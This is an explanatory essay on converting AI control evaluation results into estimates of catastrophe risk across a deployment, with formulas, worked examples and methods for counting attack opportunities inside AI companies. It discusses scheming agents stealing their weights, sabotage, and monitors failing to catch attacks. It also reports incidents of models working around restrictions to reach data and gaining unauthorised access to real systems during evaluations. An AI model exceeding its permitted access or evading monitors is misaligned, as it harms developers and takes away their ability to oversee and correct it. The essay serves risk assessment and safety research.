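# From AI control evaluation results to the risk of a whole deployment

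## What a control evaluation measures, and what a risk estimate needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. AI companies use these agents inside their own systems, where an agent with enough access could do serious damage. AI control is the branch of AI safety research that studies safeguards that work even if the agent tries to defeat them. Its main method is the control evaluation, in which researchers have an agent try to cause harm in a test environment and measure how often the safeguards catch it.

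A developer deciding whether to keep an agent in service needs a different number, the probability of a catastrophe at some point during months of use. Each estimate has to define which unacceptable outcome it counts as a catastrophe, such as the theft of the model's own weights. A control evaluation supplies some of the inputs to that probability. The rest have to come from elsewhere, and some of them come from judgement.

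### The course of a control evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes a control evaluation in *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* as a game between two teams. The blue team builds the safeguards, which usually include a monitor and human review of whatever the monitor flags. The monitor is often a second language model that reads the agent's actions and rates how suspicious they look. The blue team can also require human approval for consequential actions, restrict access to sensitive resources, or end the deployment when something looks wrong. The red team plays the attacker by configuring the model under study, or a substitute, to get past those safeguards.

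The game takes place in a proxy environment, a test setting that stands in for the real deployment, because an attack on live systems could cause the harm under study. Its builders can also include an automatic scorer that determines whether the agent reached the harmful goal. In a real deployment, nobody may ever learn of an attack that the safeguards missed.

Olmo, Zhang and Tracy of Redwood Research, a non-profit that specialises in AI control, assembled 1,000 pairs of tasks across ten software environments for *Simulated Control Evaluations* (2026). In each pair, the agent had to do a legitimate main task while also pursuing a harmful side task. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions on one pair. Five different monitors each gave every trajectory a suspicion score from 0 to 10 three times, and the researchers averaged each monitor's three scores.

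The monitor flags a trajectory for closer review when its score is above a cutoff. Olmo and colleagues set the cutoff using honest trajectories, in which the agent did only legitimate work. They chose an audit budget, b, which is the share of honest trajectories that the monitor may flag, and found the score that this share would exceed. At b = 5%, one honest trajectory in twenty goes to review, along with every attack that scores above the cutoff. A larger budget catches more attacks but takes more of the reviewers' time.

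Every attack then ends in one of three ways. The safeguards catch it in time to prevent the harm, with probability d (the catch rate). It succeeds before anyone catches it, with probability u (the uncaught success rate). Or it fails unnoticed, with probability 1 − d − u. Attacks often fail. When Olmo and colleagues ran theirs, the agent reached the harmful goal in 25.5% of them, whether or not a monitor raised the alarm. Their figures count a detected attack as a catch even if it failed.

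Researchers usually combine the two rates into a safety score, S = d / (d + u), which is the probability that a catch comes before an uncaught success. For example, if d is 70% and u is 5%, S is about 93%.

### Why evaluators assume a hostile agent

In *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Redwood Research lists the assumptions its evaluators have usually made in the attacker's favor. They assume that the agent consistently tries to subvert the safeguards, that it knows exactly which ones are in use, and that all its running copies can follow one coordinated strategy. Cryptographers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

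One reason is that such agents may come to exist while control methods are still useful. Another is that evaluators can measure a model's capabilities more easily than its willingness to attack. They can draw out its capabilities by training it on the harmful task and seeing how well it does, but a model with hidden aims could behave perfectly throughout a test of whether it would choose to attack. Finally, Redwood Research expects flawed safety arguments to become much easier to make if developers are allowed to argue that their model is too uncoordinated or too ignorant of the safeguards to attack well.

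The evaluation is pessimistic, but it does not assume that the agent always finds an action that works. The red team may study the general kind of task and practise against the monitor, but it does not see the specific test tasks, so the model has to produce each attack itself. In the group's first control evaluation, some attacks got past every safeguard. The researchers used the share that got through as a conservative estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that safety was zero.

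Researchers disagree about how far to take worst-case assumptions. UK AISI argues that near-term models are unlikely to respond optimally to safeguards, and that developers can use what they know about a model's limits to design less burdensome ones. The Redwood essay questions whether most of the risk from misaligned AI lies in situations where all the conservative assumptions hold, and suggests that only about half of control research should make those assumptions.

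### A conditional result

The red team settles the question of intent before the test begins, so the result holds only on the condition that the model is trying to cause harm. Redwood Research writes the broad aim of control experiments as estimating "P(doom | scheming)". The vertical bar reads "given", and scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. To get from there to an overall risk takes one more factor:

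P(catastrophe) = P(hostile) × P(catastrophe | hostile)

"Hostile" is shorthand for a model whose behaviour is directed at the harm. The equation covers only deliberate catastrophes, which, according to the essay *Near and medium term AI control safety cases*, require an actor with both the capability and the disposition to cause them. Catastrophes that an agent causes by mistake need a separate term. With illustrative values of 10% for the first factor and 5% for the second, the product is 0.5%, so quoting the 5% as the risk of the deployment would overstate it tenfold.

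A control evaluation provides no evidence about P(hostile). Olmo and colleagues point out that their tests measure capability, not propensity, so it does no harm if the agent can tell that its environment is simulated, because it has already been instructed to attack. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated deployment to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release, and those estimates could be inaccurate if the model can tell that the deployment is simulated.

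A risk estimate should keep P(hostile) separate from how often a hostile model attacks. Suppose a deployment has 1,000 chances to attack, the model has a 10% probability of being hostile, and a hostile model attacks at 1% of its chances. A hostile model will almost certainly attack at least once and a benign one never will, so the probability of at least one attack is almost exactly 10%. Combining the two numbers into an average attack rate of 0.1% per chance, and treating the chances as independent, gives 63% instead. That figure is wrong because all the copies of a model share its dispositions, so uncertainty about whether the model is hostile does not average out over many tasks.

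### From a rate per attack to months of use

Tests are small and deployments are large. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If the i-th query has a probability pᵢ of producing some dangerous behaviour, the probability of seeing it at least once in n queries is

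1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and values of pᵢ too small to show up in a test can add up to a near certainty. Agents at work inside a single company also generate a great deal of activity. OpenAI's account of its internal coding agents, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported it, covers tens of millions of monitored trajectories.

A control evaluation avoids part of this problem because the red team has the agent attack in every trial. A thousand trials yield a thousand attacks, while millions of ordinary trajectories may contain none. But the result is a rate per attack, and the same rate is compatible with very different risks. Suppose u is 2%. A hostile model that attacks only once during its deployment has a 2% chance of succeeding uncaught. One that makes 100 independent attacks, at a company that never reacts to a catch, has about an 87% chance of succeeding uncaught at least once.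 If the company withdrew the model at the first catch, that second figure could be far lower.

Several quantities are therefore missing, besides P(hostile):

- N, the total number of opportunities. An opportunity is a task in the deployment during which an agent could attempt the harm in question.
- a, the attack rate, which is the probability that an agent attacks at a given opportunity. In the example above it belongs to the hostile model, with P(hostile) kept outside.
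- The values of d and u in the real deployment, with its own tasks, tools and reviewers.
- The developer's response to a catch. Its simplest form is a catch limit, K, the number of caught attacks after which the developer stops using the model.
- The uncertainty in each of these.

The third item is the easiest to overlook because the evaluation seems to have supplied it already. *Near and medium term AI control safety cases* names two claims that must be true for a control result to serve as a worst-case bound. The test setting must be no harder for the attacker than the real deployment, and the red team must be good enough that it would have won if current models could. Neither claim follows from the test itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some failures may appear only in real use, and systematic evaluations of agents' reliability remain limited and unstandardised.

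Olmo and colleagues' monitors score whole trajectories, so they may detect a larger share of attacks than they would catch in time to prevent harm. In a live system, an alarm raised after the agent has finished is in time only if the harm has not yet happened.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* explains why its author became less confident in control evaluations after working with UK AISI on a detailed plan for turning them into a safety argument. The author used to think that a control evaluation could take a red team, some safeguards and computing power and produce a reliable bound on risk. The author no longer believes this, because each step, starting with the choice of test tasks, requires too many assumptions, and experiments cannot settle all of them.

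METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had to combine these kinds of evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It grouped the evidence under three questions: what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether attempts could succeed given the safeguards. A control evaluation mainly helps answer the third. METR concluded, without giving a probability, that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust.

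### Best estimates and upper bounds

Anyone who wants a probability has to choose between a best estimate and an upper bound. A best estimate uses the most realistic value for each input and is about as likely to be too high as too low. An upper bound is a figure that the true risk should not exceed, at a stated confidence level or under stated assumptions.

The observed rate and its upper bound can imply very different risks, even when no attack in the test succeeds uncaught. Suppose a red team makes 500 attacks with that result. The observed value of u is zero, but a true rate of 0.6% would still produce this result about one time in twenty, so the usual 95% upper bound is 0.6%. If a company that never reacts then faces 100 independent attacks, the risk that at least one succeeds uncaught is zero using the observed rate and 45% using the upper bound.

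Underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it when the underestimate gives developers a false sense of security. For this reason, Jones and colleagues tracked how often their forecasts of the riskiest query were too low. Their preferred method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, and a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time. Even a very accurate unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, which is a reason to want an upper bound as well as a best estimate when the outcome is a catastrophe.

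Nuclear engineers have argued over the same choice. The Safety Case Forum, a British nuclear industry group, defines conservatism in *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) as "being on the safe side", for example by putting the possible radiation dose from an accident above the best estimate. It also warns that too much conservatism is relatively common and makes safety cases larger and more expensive than necessary. Conservative factors multiply, so an analyst who doubles each of three factors to be safe ends up with eight times the best estimate. In *Best Estimate Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2008), the International Atomic Energy Agency describes an alternative that uses realistic inputs throughout and evaluates the uncertainty around the result separately.

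A control result combines pessimistic assumptions about what the agent wants and knows with a measurement of how well it carries out an attack. If an analyst multiplies that result by a mid-range guess at P(hostile), the product is neither an upper bound nor a best estimate. It isn't an upper bound because the guess may be too low, and it isn't a best estimate because the control result is for a more formidable attacker than the developer probably faces.

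## The formula that combines attacks, catches and deployment length

The formula for combining N, a, d and u into a risk depends on whether the developer carries on as before after a catch or withdraws the model. Both calculations below assume the model is hostile, so the result is then multiplied by P(hostile). In the running example, the catastrophe is the theft of the model's weights, and one successful attack that goes uncaught is enough to cause it.

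### If the developer never stops

At any one opportunity, a hostile model attacks with probability a, and the attack succeeds uncaught with probability u. The opportunity therefore ends in catastrophe with probability a·u and passes without one with probability 1 − a·u. If all N opportunities are alike and none affects the others, the probability of getting through every one of them is (1 − a·u)^N. The risk is the remainder:

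Risk without stopping = 1 − (1 − a·u)^N

The catch rate d does not appear in the formula because the developer changes nothing after a catch. A catch prevents one attack, but the next attack has the same chance of success.

When a·u is very small, the formula is almost exactly 1 − e^(−N·a·u), where e is about 2.718 and N·a·u is the expected number of uncaught successes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same expression for the probability of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, with the sum of monthly hazards in place of N·a·u. Each month's hazard is roughly the probability of losing control in that month if humans still have it when the month begins. A total hazard of 0.12 gives a probability of about 11%, and 1.39 gives 75%.

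In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call a model of this kind naive. Their version assumes that each of n parts of a deployment has an independent probability p of causing the unacceptable outcome, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. One of their objections is that developers may notice failed attempts and react. A company that caught an agent making a competent attempt to steal its own weights would probably scrutinize all similar agents more closely.

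### If the developer stops at the first catch

To keep the analysis simple, Clymer and colleagues assume the developer reacts in a fairly extreme way. When it first catches a clear and competent attempt, it withdraws all its AI systems until its safety case (the structured argument that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe) passes review again. A catastrophe then happens only if an attack succeeds before the safeguards catch one. Redwood Research, in *Catching AIs red-handed*, likewise counts a catch as a success for the safeguards.

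Each opportunity now has one of three results. With probability a·u, an attack causes a catastrophe. With probability a·d, an attack is caught and the deployment ends. Otherwise, with probability 1 − a(d + u), the deployment continues, either because the model did not attack or because its attack failed unnoticed.

For the catastrophe to happen at the k-th opportunity, the deployment must have continued through the k − 1 before it. The probability of that sequence is

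[1 − a(d + u)]^(k−1) × a·u

Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to k = N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

Risk with stopping = [u / (d + u)] × [1 − (1 − a(d + u))^N]

An attack is decisive if it ends in either a catch or an uncaught success. The first bracket is the probability that the first decisive attack is an uncaught success, which equals 1 − S because the safety score S is d / (d + u). The second bracket is the probability that at least one attack is decisive.

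As N grows, the second bracket approaches 1 and the risk levels off at 1 − S. A hostile model that keeps attacking will eventually succeed or get caught, and a longer deployment adds no risk after that. Failed attacks that go unnoticed only delay the result. The same is true of other rolls in the dice game craps when a player needs a 4 to win and loses on a 7. Three of the 36 combinations of two dice make a 4 and six make a 7, so the player wins one time in three, however many other totals come up first.

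The ceiling of 1 − S contains neither N nor a, so an evaluator who doesn't know how often a hostile model would attack can still use it as an upper bound. This requires that the measured d and u hold for the attacks the model actually makes, and that the developer really does stop.

### A worked example

All the inputs are illustrative. A hostile model has N = 1,000,000 opportunities to steal its own weights. The safeguards catch 90% of its attacks (d = 0.90), 5% succeed uncaught (u = 0.05), and the other 5% fail unnoticed. The safety score is 94.7%.

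Suppose first that the model attacks at 1 opportunity in 100,000, so it makes ten attacks on average. The expected number of uncaught successes is 0.5, so the risk is 39% without stopping and 5.3% with stopping. Nearly all of that 5.3% comes from the first attack, which has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of ending the deployment.

Now suppose that the model attacks at only 1 opportunity in 10,000,000. There is about a 90% chance that it never attacks at all. The risk is about 0.5% whether or not the developer would stop, because there is rarely a second attack to prevent. Intermediate and higher attack rates fill in the picture:

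| Attack rate (a) | Expected attacks if the deployment runs its full length | Risk without stopping | Risk with stopping at the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.50% | 0.48% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 39% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99% | 5.3% |

The risk depends on the expected number of attacks, N·a, so an attack rate means little without the size of the deployment. The scenario in *Control evaluations for safety cases* is a six-month deployment with 200 million potentially dangerous tasks, each about two hours of work for a person. At that scale, a model that attacks at 1 in 10 million opportunities makes 20 attacks on average. With the same d and u as before, the risk is 63% without stopping and 5.3% with stopping.

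Evaluators could not run a full test of a deployment of that size. *Control evaluations for safety cases* proposes measuring the success and catch rates in smaller tests and putting them into a mathematical model along with the number of tasks. If a strategy involves attacking very rarely, the evaluators increase the share of test tasks on which the model would attack, a technique called importance sampling. An event expected once in a whole deployment can then happen many times in the test.

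### Which inputs matter

The same error in an input can be harmless in one deployment and serious in another. The next table shows the example with one thing changed at a time, assuming the developer stops at the first catch.

| Change to the example | Risk when a is 1 in 100,000 | Risk when a is 1 in 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3% | 0.48% |
| Twice as many opportunities | 5.3% | 0.91% |
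| Half the uncaught successes become catches | 2.6% | 0.24% |
| Half the catches become unnoticed failures | 9.9% | 0.49% |

When the expected number of attacks is well above one, the risk depends on the ratio of u to d, and doubling N or a barely changes it because it is already at its ceiling. When the expected number is well below one, the risk is approximately N·a·u. It is then proportional to each of the three inputs, so an estimate of a that is ten times too low makes the risk estimate about ten times too low as well.

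A better monitor reduces the risk in both cases if it catches attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Catching more of the attacks that would have failed anyway helps only when the model attacks often, because the catch ends the deployment before a later attack can succeed. A developer can concentrate on measuring d and u if it claims a risk of 1 − S, but it has to defend a figure for N·a if it wants to claim a lower risk.

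Clymer and colleagues break the risk down slightly differently, multiplying the probability of at least one competent attempt by the probability that an attempt succeeds before the safeguards catch one. For independent attempts, they take the second probability to be u / (d + u). This overstates the risk if the model makes few attempts and many of them fail unnoticed, because the ratio applies to a model that keeps trying until an attempt is decisive. With illustrative values of d = 30% and u = 5%, the ratio is 14%, but a model that attacks only once has a 5% chance of success. The overstatement is small in the running example, where 95% of attacks are decisive.

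The red team may also come up with several attack strategies, each with its own a, d and u. *Control evaluations for safety cases* defines the safety of a set of safeguards as its lowest safety against any of these strategies, so an evaluator using these formulas would calculate the risk for each strategy and keep the highest figure. Averaging over the strategies would mean assuming that the model picks one at random.

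### When nobody knows whether the model is hostile

The risks above must still be multiplied by P(hostile). As Redwood Research points out in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if the developer has failed at both alignment (ensuring that the model is not scheming) and control.

In the 200-million-task scenario, the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its model is not catastrophically misaligned. If P(hostile) is the other 20%, the overall risk in the running example with ten expected attacks is 1.1% with stopping and 7.9% without. With 0.1 expected attacks, the overall risk is about 0.1% either way.

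Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable threshold for a deployment. If P(hostile) is 20% and the developer makes no claim about the attack rate, the developer needs a safety score of at least 99.5% to meet that threshold. With d still at 90%, u would have to be about 0.45%, less than a tenth of its value in the example. The developer could instead argue that a hostile model would attack no more than about once in ten million opportunities, but a control evaluation provides no evidence for that.

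More than one model may be hostile. Clymer and colleagues propose assigning a probability to each combination of safe and unsafe models, then evaluating each combination separately. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is an 18% chance that only the agent is hostile, with a 5.3% risk of catastrophe in that case, and a 2% chance that the agent and its monitor are both hostile, with a 50% risk. The total risk of catastrophe is 1.95%, and slightly more than half of it comes from the less likely combination.

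### Harms that need many successes

Some kinds of harm require more than one uncaught success. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* distinguishes concentrated failures, which take only a few bad actions, from failures that need bad behaviour across many actions. Stealing the weights or starting a rogue deployment is a concentrated failure. Sabotaging a company's safety research mostly requires many bad actions, although a few outputs may be so critical that spoiling one would cause serious problems. The essay describes a spectrum between the two kinds of failure.

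Suppose that a harm needs m uncaught successes. If the developer never stops, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability a·u. For small a·u, this is almost the same as a Poisson distribution with mean λ = N·a·u, so the risk is

1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(m−1)/(m−1)!]

With m = 1, only the first term in the bracket remains, which gives the earlier formula. In the example with ten expected attacks, λ is 0.5, so the risk without stopping is 39% for a harm that needs one success, 9% for two successes, 1.4% for three and 0.02% for five.

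But a model engaged in sabotage might act much more often than one trying to steal its weights. If it attacked at 1 in 1,000 opportunities, λ would be 50, and a harm that needed 20 successes would be almost certain.

Stopping at the first catch means that all m successes have to come before any catch. Each decisive attack succeeds with probability 1 − S, so the risk is then at most (1 − S)^m. In the example, this limit is 5.3% for one success, 0.28% for two and 0.015% for three.

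Even weak safeguards can offer protection if the harm needs enough successful acts of sabotage. Suppose the safeguards catch only 1% of acts, while 50% succeed uncaught. The ceiling on the risk is then 98% for a harm that needs one success, 67% for one that needs 20 and 1.9% for one that needs 200.

The 1.9% depends on the developer recognising a single small act as sabotage and stopping because of it. A flaw in one piece of research can easily pass for an honest mistake, and then the catch rate that matters is lower than 1%. On the other hand, the developer has more time, so a catch that would come too late to stop a theft may still stop a campaign of sabotage. Redwood Research argues that when a few actions could do great damage, it is sometimes important to block suspicious actions until someone has reviewed them. For harms that build up over many actions, slower review after the fact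 may be acceptable.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas use the same a, d and u at every opportunity. If the developer never stops and the probability of catastrophe varies between opportunities but is always small, using the average gives almost the same answer as the full product formula that Jones and colleagues use. For d and u, this must be the average over the attacks that the model makes, which may differ from the average over the test tasks.

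If a model attacks mainly where the safeguards are weak, the test average understates the risk. There may be many such places. Olmo and colleagues found that, at an audit budget of 5%, the safety score varied between categories of harmful side task with a standard deviation of 20.2 percentage points. Suppose that u is 1% at half the opportunities and 9% at the rest, and that 95% of attacks are decisive at both. The average is still 5%, but if the model attacks only at the weaker half, the ceiling is 9.5% instead of 5.3%.

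Rates can also change over time. If an agent learns about the safeguards from each unnoticed failure, its attacks become more likely to succeed, and the risk is higher than the formula gives. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the test agent a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate. Safeguards that improve during the deployment lower the risk, but not by much if the model attacks often and the developer stops at the first catch. In that case, the first attack usually determines the outcome, so the quality of the safeguards at launch matters most.

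The formulas also treat attacks as independent, but dependence between attacks can raise or lower the risk. If every attack in the example with ten expected attacks had the same outcome as the first, the risk without stopping would fall from 39% to 5% for a harm that needs one success, but rise from 0.02% to about 5% for a harm that needs five. Dependence in timing is more worrying because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, AI systems that misbehave simultaneously are more likely to cause the unacceptable outcome before the developer can respond. Ten attacks launched together would have a 40% chance of at least one uncaught success, even at a company that always stops at the first catch.

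Finally, the stopping formula assumes that the developer always stops the deployment immediately after a catch. Any delay raises the risk by allowing further attacks. Ignoring a catch also raises the risk, because an ignored catch has the same effect in the formula as an attack that fails unnoticed. If the developer acts on only half its catches, the ceiling in the example rises from 5.3% to 10%.

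A developer may have good reasons to hesitate before stopping a deployment. According to *Control evaluations for safety cases*, even one false alarm would be extremely costly if it led the company to shut everything down, and one remedy is to declare a model misaligned only on plainly convincing evidence. In that case, the d in the stopping formula should include only attacks that leave such evidence. A company might also keep using a model it knows to be scheming, a possibility Redwood Research discusses in *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*. If it does so without improving its safeguards, each catch it does not act on moves the risk in the example from 5.3% towards 39%.

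## Counting opportunities for attack inside an AI company

The running example used an invented N of one million. To replace it with a real figure, an analyst first has to decide what to count, because published figures on agents inside AI companies use several units that differ by large factors.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released some of these figures in September 2026 in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. One monitor checked the agents' actions before the actions ran and analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Another system reviewed transcripts of the work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26%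 of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

The yearly totals below are arithmetic, on the assumption that August's pace held for a whole year.

| Unit | Count over a year | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 263 million | 30,000 agents × 8,760 hours |
| Transcripts | 2.6 to 5.2 billion | 50 to 100 million a week × 52 weeks |
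| Decisions | about 12 billion | 1 billion in 31 days, scaled up to 365 |

These totals are hard to reconcile. If they all cover the same work, a transcript records only three to six minutes of an agent's time and two to five decisions. Either the transcripts are fragments of tasks, or the second system also reads activity from outside the main platform. Counting each transcript as a task gives an N ten to twenty times as large as assuming that a task takes an hour.

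### Choosing a unit

A token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step, is too small to count as an opportunity, since no single token is an attempt at anything. A tool call, which is one command or request that the agent sends to another program, can be the decisive step in an attack, but an attack may take many of them. An agent-hour starts and ends at arbitrary points, so one attack can span two agent-hours, and a single agent-hour can contain several tasks. A project that lasts weeks may allow several separate attacks.

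The task is usually the best choice because control evaluations run one task at a time, so their d and u already describe a whole attack on a whole task. But deployment tasks may be much longer than test tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could handle work that takes a person at least 16 hours. If the test tasks take an hour, a 16-hour deployment task gives the agent many more chances to start an attack, so an attack rate measured on the test tasks may be too low for the deployment task.

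Sometimes the available records determine which unit can be counted. A summary on the site jc-aiwiki describes an Anthropic study of how independently agents work. The researchers could see whole sessions only for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In traffic from outside customers' software, they could see individual tool calls but could not group them into sessions.

There is also no fixed conversion between units such as actions and instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude does more work per instruction when the user knows the subject well. A ratio of actions to instructions that holds for a company's senior engineers could be quite wrong for its other staff.

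### Matching the rates to the unit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the million opportunities in the running example are trajectories of 100 actions each, and that a hostile model attacks in one trajectory in a million. It makes one attack on average, and the risk is 4.9% if the developer doesn't stop after catching an attack. An analyst who mistakenly multiplies the rate per trajectory by the 100 million actions gets 100 expected attacks and a risk of 99%. If the developer stops at the first catch, the mistake is harder to notice, because the risk only rises from 3.2% to its ceiling of 5.3%. The opposite mistake, multiplying a rate per action by the number of trajectories, makes the expected number of attacks 100 times too small.

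An analyst who has only a rate per action, a₁, can convert it. If an attack is equally likely to begin at any of the L actions in a trajectory, independently of the others, the rate per trajectory is

a = 1 − (1 − a₁)^L

which is close to L·a₁ when a₁ is very small. Here a₁ has to be the rate at which attacks begin. An attack that takes 30 harmful actions is still one attack, and an analyst who divides the number of harmful actions by the number of all actions will overstate a₁ thirtyfold.

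The catch rate also depends on the unit. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of recognising each harmful action, independently of the rest. Over an attack of 30 such actions, the chance that it recognises at least one is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If every alarm comes in time, its catch rate is therefore 10% per action and 96% per attack. The uncaught success rate, u, has no useful value for most single actions, because success takes the whole attack. If u is 2% per attack, pairing it with the 10% per-action catch rate gives a ceiling of 17% on the risk with stopping, while pairing it with the 96% per-attack rate gives 2%.

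### From total activity to opportunities

Most tasks that agents do in a company give them no chance to cause the harm in question. An analyst can estimate how many do by multiplying the total number of tasks by the share in which the agent has the access the harm requires, and then by the share of those in which the agent could complete the harm.

Suppose a company's agents finish 200 million tasks in six months. That is a plausible order of magnitude, since 30,000 agents working around the clock would do it if each task took about 40 minutes. Suppose also that an agent can reach the systems that hold the model's weights in 5% of the tasks, and could complete a theft in 10% of those. Both percentages are illustrative. An agent could then reach those systems in 10 million tasks and complete a theft in one million, so N in the running example is one million.

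The attack rate has to be the rate among the tasks that remain. A model that attacks only when it has access might attack in one in 100,000 of the final million tasks, which is one in 20 million of all tasks. Either rate gives ten expected attacks when multiplied by the number of tasks it refers to. But an analyst who tests the model only in situations where it has access, and then multiplies the resulting rate by all 200 million tasks, will get 2,000 expected attacks.

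Companies have published some information about access, mostly in general terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February describes heavy internal use of Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, for research, model training and security, both with and without human operators. By April the company was using Mythos Preview, often with wider access and less frequent human interaction than earlier models had. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but the model still had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company considered. Anthropic could not rule out any of the six routes to serious harm it had identified based on limited access alone.

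That statement describes the model as a whole, but an estimate needs the share of tasks that offer the opportunity. A model has "the opportunity" to steal its weights whether it gets the necessary access in half of its tasks or in one in a million. The counts would also differ greatly among the six routes, which include stealing the model's own weights and planting hidden weaknesses in code. Perhaps few coding tasks give an agent access to the weights, but a great many let it change important code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems.

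The share with access should take into account access that an agent could obtain, as well as its listed permissions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact, but they show that a list of permissions can understate what an agent can reach.

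Whether an agent could complete the harm depends partly on whether the company could undo it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. A theft of weights is complete once the copy is beyond the company's reach. A change to code may cause no catastrophe if the company finds and reverses it within a month, so a task counts as an opportunity for that harm only if the effect could last long enough to cause it.

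At this stage, an analyst can easily include the effect of safeguards in the count by mistake. In its February report, Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably execute complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. Limited ability can justify removing tasks from N, but the effect of review belongs in d and u. If an analyst removes 90% of the tasks because a reviewer would probably stop an attack there, and then uses a catch rate that includes the same reviewer, the analyst counts the reviewer twice and underestimates the expected number of uncaught successes by a factor of ten.

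Outsiders have little information for reproducing such a count. The four companies in METR's risk assessment gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, but they could redact or anonymise what it published, and its public summary has no figures for how much they used AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the agents did significant engineering work and that, when progress was easy to check, they could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks.

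### Opportunities that span several sessions

Some harms may require several agents, or one agent working over several sessions. Anthropic reported in April that, to test its auditing methods, it had trained a model that misbehaved only after working in several contexts with the same memory file. That model's attack rate would have been zero in a single fresh session.

An analyst can deal with this by grouping sessions that share files, memory or messages and counting each group as one opportunity. A million sessions in groups of 20 make 50,000 opportunities (again, an illustration). The attack rate then has to be the probability of an attack anywhere in the group, and d the probability that the safeguards catch it before the harm occurs. The analyst has to form the groups before applying the access filter, because two sessions that each lack part of the access needed for a harm may have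 all of it between them.

Counting combinations of sessions would inflate N. If 1,000 sessions have one half of the access needed for an attack and another 1,000 have the other half, there are a million possible pairs. But at most 1,000 attacks could happen without reusing a session, and the sessions that actually share information may form only a few dozen groups.

### Activity missing from the count

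Logs can miss a lot of activity. iXBT, a Russian technology site, reported one case in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for Anthropic staff turned off logging and some safety filters on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. About 133 million conversations there never reached any monitoring system. Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts and found no clearly malicious use, but it concluded that other unknown problems were now more likely.

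Those were conversations with contractors, so probably few of them would have given a model a chance to steal its weights. It is more worrying that Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report. Scaling up a log to allow for a few lost records would not have corrected that omission. A better check is to compare the log with a total from elsewhere, such as the number of tokens the company's servers processed, and find out what caused the difference.

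Unlogged opportunities may also be more dangerous than logged ones, because monitors that rely on the logs cannot catch attacks there. Suppose the running example also has 10,000 unlogged opportunities, and half of all attacks there succeed uncaught. They add only 1% to N, but at the same attack rate they add as many expected successes as 100,000 logged opportunities would.

The count should also include training and evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. A count that excluded evaluations because they were assumed to be isolated would have missed all three.

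Most training and evaluation tasks offer no opportunity for real harm unless their isolation fails, so the number of opportunities depends on how often that happens. For illustration, if isolation failed in one in 100,000 of a billion such tasks, there would be 10,000 opportunities. They would probably be clustered, since one faulty environment can expose every run that uses it. These runs also need their own attack rates. The models in the three incidents were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a cybersecurity evaluation may ask a model to break into something. We can learn little about either situation from the attack rate in everyday coding work.

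The count should start before a model's public release and include models that the company never releases. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview extensively, and all the severe incidents that Anthropic found in its alignment assessment of that model involved those versions. In August the company was using an unreleased model heavily for internal work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Counting each model or version separately lets the analyst give each its own attack rate and P(hostile).

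### Growth during the period

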